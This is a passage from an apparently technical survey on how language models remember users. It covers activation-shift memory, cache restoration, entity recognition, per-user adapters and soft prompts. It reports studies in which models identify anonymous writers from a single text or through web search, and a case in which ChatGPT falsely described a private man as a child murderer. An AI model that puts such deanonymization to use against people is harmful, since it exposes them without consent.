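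Jumle had predicted a clear gain at both strengths 1 and 2, and a clear advantage over every control. That prediction failed on both models, but the result depends on the judge, because the original one was the strictest about coherence. By a majority vote of three judges from other model families, the gain at strength 2 was 0.36 and 0.28, and the memory beat the controls. Jumle concludes that leanings transfer within a narrow range of strengths. The evidence for some transfer at strength 1 is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. No person checked the judges' labels, although the original plan called for it.

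The effects also varied widely around the average. Memories that the user was vegetarian, vegan, an early riser or fond of quiet had strong effects, while memories that the user had coeliac disease, lactose intolerance or young children had none. Single choices, such as living in Norway, barely changed the replies at any strength.

### A dislike that comes back as a like

The wrong version of this memory would most hurt the user who can't stand jazz. The outcome depends on what the system subtracts to compute the shift. Jumle tried three options for each dislike and measured the change in the judge's score at strength 1. A positive number means the replies avoided what the user dislikes.

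| What the system subtracts | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The opposite remark ("I'm a huge jazz fan.") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of eight similar remarks ("I can't stand rock music.") | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| The follow-up message with no remark before it | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Only subtracting the opposite remark gave the right result. Subtracting the average of similar remarks instead led the larger model to suggest "Jazz Classics: Miles Davis, Bill Evans, or Chet Baker" to a user who had said they couldn't stand jazz.

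Subtracting one remark's activations from another's removes whatever the two remarks share. "I can't stand jazz" and "I'm a huge jazz fan" share the topic, so the attitude is left. "I can't stand jazz" and "I can't stand rock" share the attitude, so mostly the topic of jazz is left, and adding it back makes jazz more likely. If the system subtracts only the follow-up message, both topic and attitude remain, but the topic has the stronger effect. Jumle attributes this to language models' weak representation of negation, which earlier work had found. For positive statements, such as being a keen hiker, the topic and the attitude have similar effects, and all three methods worked in the same direction.

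The logit lens results match the replies. In the last layer, the shifts from opposite remarks favoured words on the side the user likes, while the other two kinds favoured words for the disliked thing. The reversal was tested on only eight dislikes, one of which Jumle dropped for the smaller model because it had too little effect even in the context window. Still, the reversal appeared under every judge from another family that passed the check, and those judges gave larger effects than the original judge. The larger Qwen judge gave the same direction every time, though its result for the third method was less certain.

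A working product would have to generate an opposite remark for each thing a user says, to use as a comparison. Jumle reports that a larger model can write these remarks, and that storing the topic and the attitude separately also works if the system already has the attitude. Reading the attitude automatically from the activations remains unsolved. A text note such as "User dislikes jazz" avoids this problem because it states the attitude explicitly.

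### The fixed-average account

Jumle attributes all of these results to the difference between a fixed vector and attention. While the remark is in the context window, the model attends to it again for each question and takes the information relevant to that question. The store keeps one average and adds it at every position where the gate is open.

A little notation makes the loss visible. Let $d(x)$ be the change that the remark would cause in the activations if it were in the context window when the user asked question $x$. It splits into two parts:

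$$d(x) = \bar{d} + r(x)$$

The first part, $\bar{d}$, is the average over questions, and $r(x)$ is the part specific to question $x$. The stored shift estimates $\bar{d}$, so $r(x)$ is lost. For "I'm vegetarian", the average captures most of the effect, since the remark pushes nearly every answer about food in the same direction. A dog's name is needed only at the point in a sentence where the dog is named, and averaging leaves only a general push to say "Pepper".

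In a follow-up test, Jumle looked at where a model reads such a fact while it is still in the context window. Jumle gave the model the text "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and then the same text with "Rocky" as the name. Jumle then copied activations from the Pepper version into the Rocky version at a single position and measured how far the model's preference moved from Rocky to Pepper, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 a complete switch. Copying at the word "dog" in the question scored 0.00 in every layer, while copying at the name itself scored 1.00.

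The second result is trivial in the earliest layers, where copying the activations amounts to changing the word. But the effect lasted until late in the network, and the word "dog" never acquired a copy of the name, although it comes after the name and could have. This matches the lookback account, in which the model leaves a fact where the user stated it and fetches it when needed. A vector that the system adds at other positions on Friday doesn't recreate the position from which the model would have fetched the name.

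The test covered seven facts and two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B, but not the 9B model. The evidence is also indirect, because the test locates the source of a fact in context but doesn't show that averaging is why the stored version fails. Another possible reason is that nobody trained these models to use a vector that appears in the middle of their computation. Jumle mentions a design that trains the memory and the model together and does carry facts, so the failure may be limited to this kind of activation memory in a frozen model.

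The account also fits some of the preference results poorly. Coeliac disease affects answers about food as consistently as vegetarianism does, so its average effect should have survived too. Perhaps avoiding gluten requires more reasoning about each dish than avoiding meat. The study has too few items to settle that, and both models it tested are small and from the same family. Jumle describes the account as an interpretation, not a proof.

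Even the successful shifts do not fully represent a person. A preference such as vegetarianism can be available on Friday and change the answers, but the key describes a situation and the shift describes a trait. Neither identifies the user, so the system would have to store the memory under an account, as it does with a written note. Jumle also warns that a model can present a stored trait as its own, which would make sense if the shift had lost the tag that tied the trait to the user.

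### Skills stored as steering vectors

Some information is useful as a constant addition to a model's activations. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to store skills for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. Their agents worked in four simulated environments, including a shopping website and a household where the agent finds and moves objects.

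The system compares activations from successful and failed attempts at past tasks. If the agent never succeeded at a task, the system compares the useful steps of a failed attempt with the useless ones, such as repeating the same command. For a new task, it combines the activation differences from the most similar past tasks into one vector, which it adds to the activations at every step.

For Qwen3-8B, the average score over the four environments rose from 30.6 without memory to 36.3. Written instructions did slightly better, at 37.9, and the two together reached 41.9. Two simpler methods that used one fixed vector for all tasks scored 22.8 and 31.9, so most of the benefit came from choosing memories that suited the task. In one object-heating task, the agent took 14 steps with steering and 33 without it.

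A habit such as searching systematically, or not repeating a failed command, applies at most steps of a task, and the agent doesn't have to combine it with a name or a date. But Zhao and colleagues list steering the agent the same way throughout a task as a limitation, because different stages may need different behaviour. They kept facts and user preferences in text, and Jumle's results largely support that decision, with broad leanings as a partial exception. A skill memory also doesn't need to record who the user is, since the lesson about heating an object is the same for everyone. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a system that does store a compact set of steering data for each user, in place of written notes.

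### Restoring cached states

Restoring Monday's cached states avoids the averaging, because the model can then attend to "jazz" in its original place, next to "can't stand", when it processes Friday's question.

Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose a personal assistant that saves the cache of every past conversation together with its text. They describe restoring a cache as equivalent to rereading the conversation if several conditions hold. The model's weights and all the preceding text, including the product's instructions, must be the same. The new question must continue the numbering of positions, and the system must not have compressed or altered the stored numbers. The two computations are then mathematically identical, apart from small rounding differences. The restored cache therefore also reproduces what the model had inferred about the user at that point, including any guess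 about age or gender. It can produce answers faster than rereading the transcript would, but it can't make them better.

That speed takes a lot of storage. In a standard model, the cache for one token takes up

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values in each layer), $d$ the length of each key or value, and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. For most of the models that Kfir and Kfir considered, the total comes to between 31,000 and 328,000 bytes per token, so "I can't stand jazz", at about five tokens, would need somewhere between 155 kilobytes and 1.6 megabytes. A user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant would fill 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes in a year. The text of the same conversations would take about 49 megabytes.

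A saved cache also stops working when the provider changes the model, because the new weights would produce different activations from the same text. The system then has to recompute the cache from the text. Kfir and Kfir therefore treat the text as the real record and the cache as a way to save time. Their paper presents a design with cost estimates, but they have not yet measured how well such an assistant answers.

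Working versions exist on a smaller scale. *llama.cpp*, a program for running open models on one's own computer, can save a cache and restore it later. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically for several agents on one device. It compresses each agent's cache to save space, but an exact match is then no longer guaranteed.

Reusing the cache from one conversation is easier than combining caches from many. A user who has talked to an assistant for months has hundreds of saved caches, and the model computed each one without seeing the others. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) measured the effect of simply joining such caches in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* One of their tests used 13 to 16 sessions of a long dialogue, with questions that the model could answer after reading all the sessions in order but not without them. With joined caches,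 Qwen3-14B lost 36 percent of these answers and Qwen3-32B lost 46 percent.

The model processes a later session differently when it has the earlier ones in context, and separately computed caches lack that influence. In tests with encyclopedia passages, Peng and colleagues found that many wrong answers named something from a similar passage nearby. Clashing tags may add to the confusion, since every session has its own first person and first fact, but the researchers did not test this. Recomputing part of the joined cache helps. With 5 percent of the tokens recomputed, three smaller models kept 71 to 85 percent of the answers in the dialogue test.

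Kfir and Kfir's system restores the cache of each past conversation separately instead of joining the caches. It adds the new question to each restored conversation and has the model write a short answer with dated quotations, or report that it found nothing relevant. Another step combines these extracts into a reply. If a question depends on several conversations, the system processes their text together instead. For Friday's request, the restored Monday session would supply a dated line about jazz, and the step that writes the recommendation would receive that line as text.

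## People the model already knows from its training data

A stored note or restored cache has to come from something the user typed earlier, but training has already put information about some people into the shared weights. A model can discuss Joyce Carol Oates's novels in separate conversations without a stored profile. If Oates herself opened a chat, how much she benefited would depend on how the model recalls facts about her and whether it can identify her as the user.

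### How a name triggers recall

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced how Gemma 2, an open model from Google, answers questions about named people and things in *Do I Know This Entity?* A name usually takes up several tokens, and attention in the early layers combines them at the last one. Later attention heads pick out facts stored under that name, such as a birthplace, and move them to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

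The researchers also found a signal for whether the model has any facts to recall. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a list of activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each direction $j$ then received a score:

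$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names for which the direction is active. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Steering experiments showed that the model uses this signal. Steering the smaller Gemma 2 model along the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every question, even one about a famous player, and weakened the attention heads that fetch facts. Steering it along the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

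Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. It therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

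The same failure happens without any intervention when the model recognises a name but has little else stored about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer.

A model can be more or less familiar with a person, depending on its training data. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked twelve models about 1,200 Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. A probe estimated the model's familiarity with each name before the model wrote anything. In models with extra training on Polish text, this estimate rose with the number of visits to the name's Wikipedia page, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other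 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although they could still tell real names from invented ones.

Only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, declined any questions by default. Steering it towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for questions about well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, and steering it in the opposite direction cut the rate for unknown names from 73 percent to zero.

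A signal of ignorance can also be present and lose. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the model's score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of a reply such as "I don't know":

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The model tends to answer when $\Delta$ is positive. In ten open models, some parts of the network raised $\Delta$ in the earlier layers, and other parts lowered it later, often too weakly. On average, $\Delta$ stayed positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, although it was clearly lower for them than for answerable ones. The questions covered many subjects, not just people, so the finding adds to the account of half-recognised names but doesn't test it.

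### A neuron for Barack Obama

The familiarity signal is the same for Michael Jordan and LeBron James, so it cannot pick out either of them. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something that could. They gave language models varied prompts about 200 popular people and places, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each name, they searched for a neuron, a single unit in one layer, whose activation at the end of the name was both strong and steady. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score was

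$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{sd}(z)}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level in ordinary text, and $\text{sd}(z)$ is its standard deviation across the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the names.

The team then multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump barely changed, at 0.996. Suppressing the matching neuron had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 names.

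In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average activations of a named entity, and activated a single neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. With the matching neuron, a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent with another name's neuron. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron.

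A model's weights can therefore contain something specific to one famous person that changes the model's answers about that person and few others. It is unclear how common this is, because the evidence from the other six models was weaker and all 200 names were well known.

### Whose names the models recognise

Few people are famous enough for a model to know them from its training data. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, companies and other named things. Each question included a short description, such as the person's job, to distinguish people with the same name. A judge model gave credit only for a correct and specific fact that nobody could guess from the description. Invented people scored at most 0.02 on a scale where 1 means every model recognised the name.

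| Group | Average share of models that recognised each name |
| --- | --- |
| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through named things they have made, such as a method or a prize-winning paper. A medal alone or a place in a long author list adds little to recognition. Most assistant users have probably left less text under their names than a mathematics medallist, so they would presumably score close to zero for recognition.

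The description in the question also matters. One of the study's examples is Wei Zhang, a mathematics professor at MIT. Many people have that name, so if a user signs only "Wei Zhang", the model could easily attribute the professor's career to the wrong person.

### Recognising the person who is typing

Anyone can type a famous name, so a name in the conversation doesn't establish who the user is. A product may also insert the account holder's name, but then the link between the user and the name comes from stored text. If neither the user nor the product supplies a name, the main clue to the user's identity is their writing.

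In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words of her unpublished writing to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. She was using incognito mode with memory off. She got the same result on a friend's computer and through the developer interface. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers.

The LessWrong post *Claude knows who you are* reports a similar result for a much less prominent writer. In one chat Claude claimed to know nothing about him, and in another it named him from two new paragraphs about a hobby he had hardly ever mentioned online. The replies were mixed. One commenter had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from the subject matter than from the style.

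Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on a large scale. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of the author's writing. They mostly avoided Anthropic's coding program because, in an early run, it had quoted the account owner's email address while identifying a text by that owner. To the user, this kind of recognition from account data can look the same as recognition from the model's weights.

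Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so a model could not have memorised who wrote which review. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49 percent, Gemini 4 Argon for 38 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 percent. The reviewers were researchers, many of whom had published a good deal under their own names.

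The team also tested Fable 5.2 on public texts that appeared after its training data ended. The model gave the correct username for 31 percent of comments from the discussion site Reddit. The rate was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the previous year, and 2 percent for people who had not posted there at all. The model named the writer for all 15 stories by people with over a million ratings on the book site Goodreads, but for only 4 percent of stories by people with no profile there.

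Exposure in the training data probably explains most of this difference. The models separately rated how familiar they were with each name, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly named who wrote 76 percent of the reviews by those it rated 3. More reasoning helped mainly with people in between. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 percent at the highest.

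Models can recognize writers by their topics and citations as well as their style. For each of 34 recent papers on language technology, the team gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked which researchers worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 percent of the papers, and for 53 percent when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it was right for 76 percent. Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of the public reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of the others. When Gemini rewrote Reddit comments to hide their authors' style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17 to 10 percent, so the rewritten comments still contained some identifying clues.

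The researchers in these experiments asked the model to name the author. They didn't test whether a model recognises a frequent Reddit user who asks for a recipe, or whether it then answers differently. Piper also asked the model to name the author, so her result doesn't settle this either.

### Recognition with web search

A model with web search doesn't need to know a person from its training data to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent). When it gave a name, it was right about 90 percent of the time. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

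The same agent identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves. The Hacker News figure is probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, because everyone in that test had chosen to link their account to their real name.

Desai and colleagues' models had only one text and what they had learned in training, while the agent had a profile built from many posts and could search for the answer. Search can find someone who became known last week, or whose only trace is a page on an employer's website. But in a new conversation, the agent would need the search results again or a stored note about the person.

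### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that it described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to noyb, a digital rights group in Vienna, the answer included the claim that he had murdered both boys and tried to murder a third son. None of this had happened, but Holmen said ChatGPT had the age gap between his children roughly right.

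The roughly correct age gap suggests the model had some accurate information about him, though it could also be a lucky guess. The answer resembles a failure Anthropic traced in Claude, in which a slightly familiar name switches off the default refusal and the model makes up the rest. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened in ChatGPT.

On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint on behalf of Holmen with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The group argues that OpenAI violated Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and train the model further to stop it producing such results. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

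The case is still pending 20 months after the filing, according to noyb's case page. The page's last entry, from June 2025, records that the Irish Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority.

ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story about Holmen. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that ChatGPT now searches the web for information about people. If so, the search results may be overriding what the model would still produce from its weights alone. In a 2024 case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Holmen had no entry he could delete, as a user can with a false note in a stored profile.

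### Recognition as a handle on the user

A model's knowledge, stored in its weights, of a famous person with a distinctive name, such as Barack Obama, meets the three tests for a handle fairly well. It is specific to one individual, available in every new conversation, and able to change the answers. But it changes answers about Obama, whoever is asking. To treat Obama as the user, the model also has to identify him as the person typing.

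A model can recognize only some people from their writing, and it needs a fair amount of text to do so. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, while many chat messages are a single line. A system that relied on style alone could also mistake an impostor for the user. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users. For 74 of the 166 accounts it knew best, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated.

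The knowledge also stops at the training cutoff, the date after which no new text is included in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues tested Gemma 2 on the titles of 283 songs released after its cutoff, and the "unknown" directions were active more often for those than for older titles. Fable 5.2's cutoff is June 2026, so if a novelist told an interviewer in July that she had gone off jazz, its weights would not contain that preference. The next model's training data may include the interview, but that model may also be worse at recognising her. One commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are*, another LessWrong post, found that a newer model did worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of writing samples.

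The dinner host who can't stand jazz has probably published nothing, so the model has no earlier writing to match and no facts to recall. The weights would encode the dislike of jazz only if somebody trained them on the host's conversations.

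## Adapters and vectors trained for one user

To train on one user's conversations without changing the model for everyone, researchers leave the shared weights as they are and train a separate adapter or user vector for each user. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, and a user vector is a list of numbers that the shared model takes in along with the text. The system saves the adapter or vector under the user's account and loads it again for later conversations.

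### A private set of extra weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input, the list $x$, by a matrix $W_0$. The usual kind of adapter, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad Wx = W_0x + B(Ax)$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. $A$ reduces the input to 8 numbers, and $B$ expands those into a correction to the layer's output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together contain 65,536 numbers.

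In 2024 Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues proposed training one adapter for each user, a method they called One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general name for training a few extra weights instead of the whole model.) Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, write out its two steps. The developer first trains one adapter on everybody's data, so that the model learns the task, such as writing headlines. Then the developer trains a further adapter on the history of a single user $u$. Leaving out scaling factors, the weights for that user are

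$$W_u = W_0 + BA + B_uA_u$$

The history $\mathcal{H}_u$ consists of requests $q$ and the answers $a$ that the user gave or wrote. Training looks for the $A_u$ and $B_u$ that make those answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{A_u,\,B_u}\; -\sum_{(q,a)\,\in\,\mathcal{H}_u} \log p(a \mid q)$$

When the user returns, the system loads $A_u$ and $B_u$ alongside the shared model. The context window doesn't need to contain any text about the user. If the user has written a lot about music, the adapter will shift the model's music recommendations toward that writing. But a single remark about jazz would be one training example among many, and this kind of training doesn't mark it as a fact to remember.

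A typical adapter of this kind has rank 8 and covers two matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, in each of 32 layers. Its size is

$$32 \times 2 \times 8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 4{,}194{,}304$$

numbers, or about 8.4 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A text profile of 2,000 words takes about 12 kilobytes, some 700 times less. For a billion users, the adapters would fill 8.4 petabytes and the profiles 12 terabytes. An adapter is still far smaller than a saved cache of the user's conversations, and it stays the same size however long the history becomes.

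Much of that space holds repeated information. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared adapters they had trained separately for different users. From one group of users, they identified 32 directions in which adapters commonly change a layer's output, less than 1 percent of the possible directions. These accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes made by other users' adapters, depending on the task, while random directions accounted for less than 1 percent. Li and colleagues found a similar overlap inside single adapters, where different layers had learned nearly the same correction. By sharing what was common, they stored over 95 percent fewer numbers per user, with about the same quality of writing.

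Sui and colleagues propose a method that keeps a shared bank of 32 small corrections, uses the person's history to select the relevant ones, and adjusts their mixture for each request. For each user, it trains only a code of eight numbers, which takes up 16 bytes.

Most of what is specific to the user comes from the user's history rather than the 16-byte code, so the system still has to keep the history or a summary of its features. In a task where the model had to tag films as the user would, the full method was right 64.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was 63.4 percent without the code and the machinery that applies it, and 49.7 percent when the researchers picked the corrections at random instead of by the user's history.

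### Producing an adapter from a profile

OPPU requires a separate training job for each user, and another when the user's tastes change. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, a method that replaces those jobs with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network.

The language model first summarizes the user's history. The system adds the few past items most relevant to the current request, and an embedding model turns all of this text into one list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list, together with a label for the layer and the matrix, and produces the $A$ and $B$ for that place in the model. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on many users at once, adjusting it until its adapters predicted what each user did next. It can then produce an adapter for a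 new user in a single pass, which took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with about 20 seconds to train a LoRA adapter with OPPU. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, but it only had to be done once.

An adapter made this way translates a text profile into weights, and its performance depends heavily on that text. On users chosen to be unlike those in the training data, the generated adapters reached 58.1 percent accuracy in classification tasks, compared with 56.2 percent when the written summary was the only input. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy to 53.5 percent, about the same as the model without any personalization. But using a random user profile lowered accuracy by only about one point, so it is unclear how closely the adapters fit individuals.

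*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a version for phones, which may have enough memory to run a small language model but not to train it. The hypernetwork uses the language model already on the phone to read samples of the owner's writing, then produces an adapter without any data leaving the device. Afterwards the phone can delete the hypernetwork's extra parts.

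The tests used two small Gemma models to write product reviews, Reddit posts and titles for scholarly papers. For reviews and posts, the generated adapters gave better results than a single shared adapter for more than three quarters of users in almost every setting. Paper titles were hard to personalize with any method.

A hypernetwork combines patterns it has learned from other people. Augenstein and colleagues therefore expect it to work badly for an "iconoclastic" user, someone who differs greatly from the average, and they think little besides training on that person's own data would help.

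### Soft prompts and user vectors

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the model's first layer. A soft prompt is a set of embeddings learned directly in training that don't correspond to any words. The system places them before the message, and the model attends to them as it would to ordinary tokens. A developer can train a soft prompt for one user much like an adapter, by adjusting its numbers until the model assigns a higher probability to the user's own texts.

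In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each user a soft prompt eight tokens long. For a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, the prompt contains 32,768 numbers, about 1/130 the size of an OPPU adapter. Their system, TAP-PER, adds a second set of vectors, which it computes for each request from the user's past records, giving more weight to recent and relevant ones.

How much each part contributes depends on the task. In tagging films, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 65.7 percent without the user's soft prompt, but only to 73.3 percent without the vectors from the records. The records mattered more in predicting how many stars a user would give a product, where the average error rose from 0.170 to 0.241 stars without them and to 0.188 without the soft prompt. The records also take up most of the storage. For 500 past items, the system stores roughly 4.1 megabytes per user,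 about sixty times as much as the soft prompt.

A fixed soft prompt is the same for every question, which is a weakness it has in common with the untrained activation shifts that Jumle tested. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, designed a memory that responds to the question. Each user has a matrix $M_u$ whose rows, called slots, are learned lists of numbers. When a question $x$ arrives, a small embedding model turns it into a list $e(x)$, and a network shared by all users computes

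$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_Q\,e(x)\,(W_K M_u)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_V M_u$$

The formula is ordinary attention, with slots in place of earlier tokens. The softmax function makes the slots' shares in the mixture add up to 1. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are shared matrices, and $d$ is a length used to keep the numbers in a reasonable range. After some further processing, the result becomes one vector of a soft prompt. The system repeats this for several sets of slots, so a question about dinner music and one about tax can produce different soft prompts from the same memory.

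The system fills the slots by working through the user's history in chunks. It computes a soft prompt from one chunk and adjusts the slots so that this soft prompt helps the model predict the next. This process never uses the questions the system will later answer. In one test, the system stored about 65,000 numbers per user, which would take about 130 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, represent each person with a vector of just 128 numbers, meant to capture personality. A small network shared by all users turns the vector into a soft prompt 24 tokens long. Training adjusts a person's vector until the language model assigns high probability to that person's posts. It also requires the vector to predict those posts better than another person's vector does, by a set margin. Otherwise the network could ignore the vector and learn one soft prompt that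 suits everybody. For a new person, an encoder estimates the vector from up to 32 posts, and about 30 seconds of further training refines it.

To test the vectors, Cho and Cheong had the model answer questions such as what it would do in its first ten minutes at a party where it knew only one person. A scorer they had trained on real people's posts then estimated a Myers-Briggs personality type from the answers. When the model used a person's vector, the estimates scored 0.782 against that person's type, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the vector, they scored 0.656 when the model had five of the person's posts in its context window and 0.578 when it had a written summary of ten posts. They scored 0.468 with the vector of another person chosen at random.

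That last comparison is good evidence that the vector contains something about the particular person, but it is less clear what. Forum users reported their own Myers-Briggs types, and the test has weaker scientific support than the Big Five, the personality scale that most psychologists prefer. On two collections of texts with Big Five scores, the signal was weak for every method, and no method was consistently best.

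Adapters and user vectors can also merge into one another. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, share $A$ and $B$ among all users and put a user vector $z_u$ between them:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

Each number in $z_u$ sets how strongly one of the shared corrections applies to that user. An encoder estimates the vector from a few past interactions, and the method does particularly well when only one interaction is available.

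### Comparisons on tasks of taste and style

Most comparisons of trained weights with retrieval or written profiles use LaMP, a benchmark built from records of what people did. The model must tag a film or categorize a news article as a given user would, predict the user's star rating from a review, or write a headline, a paper title or a tweet in the user's style. For the writing tasks, the usual measure is ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

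Sui and colleagues compared the options on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They started each option from a model with the same training in the task itself. Most tasks had about 100 test users.

| Task | No user information | Retrieval | OPPU adapter | Shared bank and eight-number code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
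| Star ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The private adapter beat retrieval in five of the six tasks, though its lead for tweets was tiny. The biggest gains were in film tags and star ratings, which depend on taste. An adapter trained on all of a person's ratings can capture how strict they are with stars better than a few retrieved examples can.

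Cao and colleagues ran most of the same tasks on the newer Llama 3.1 and also tested text profiles. For film tags, TAP-PER reached 75.1 percent accuracy and OPPU 67.9 percent. Retrieval (59.8 percent) and text profiles (59.6 percent) were barely more accurate than a model with no user information (59.5 percent). Retrieval made predictions of star ratings worse, with an average error of at least 0.375 stars, compared with 0.286 without user information.

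Retrieval added eight points for film tags in one of these studies and almost nothing in the other, so much of the apparent advantage of trained weights depends on how well the researchers set up retrieval. Combining retrieval with trained weights doesn't reliably help. When Cao and colleagues added retrieved text to OPPU's adapter, accuracy rose slightly for news categories but fell from 67.9 to 54.2 percent for film tags.

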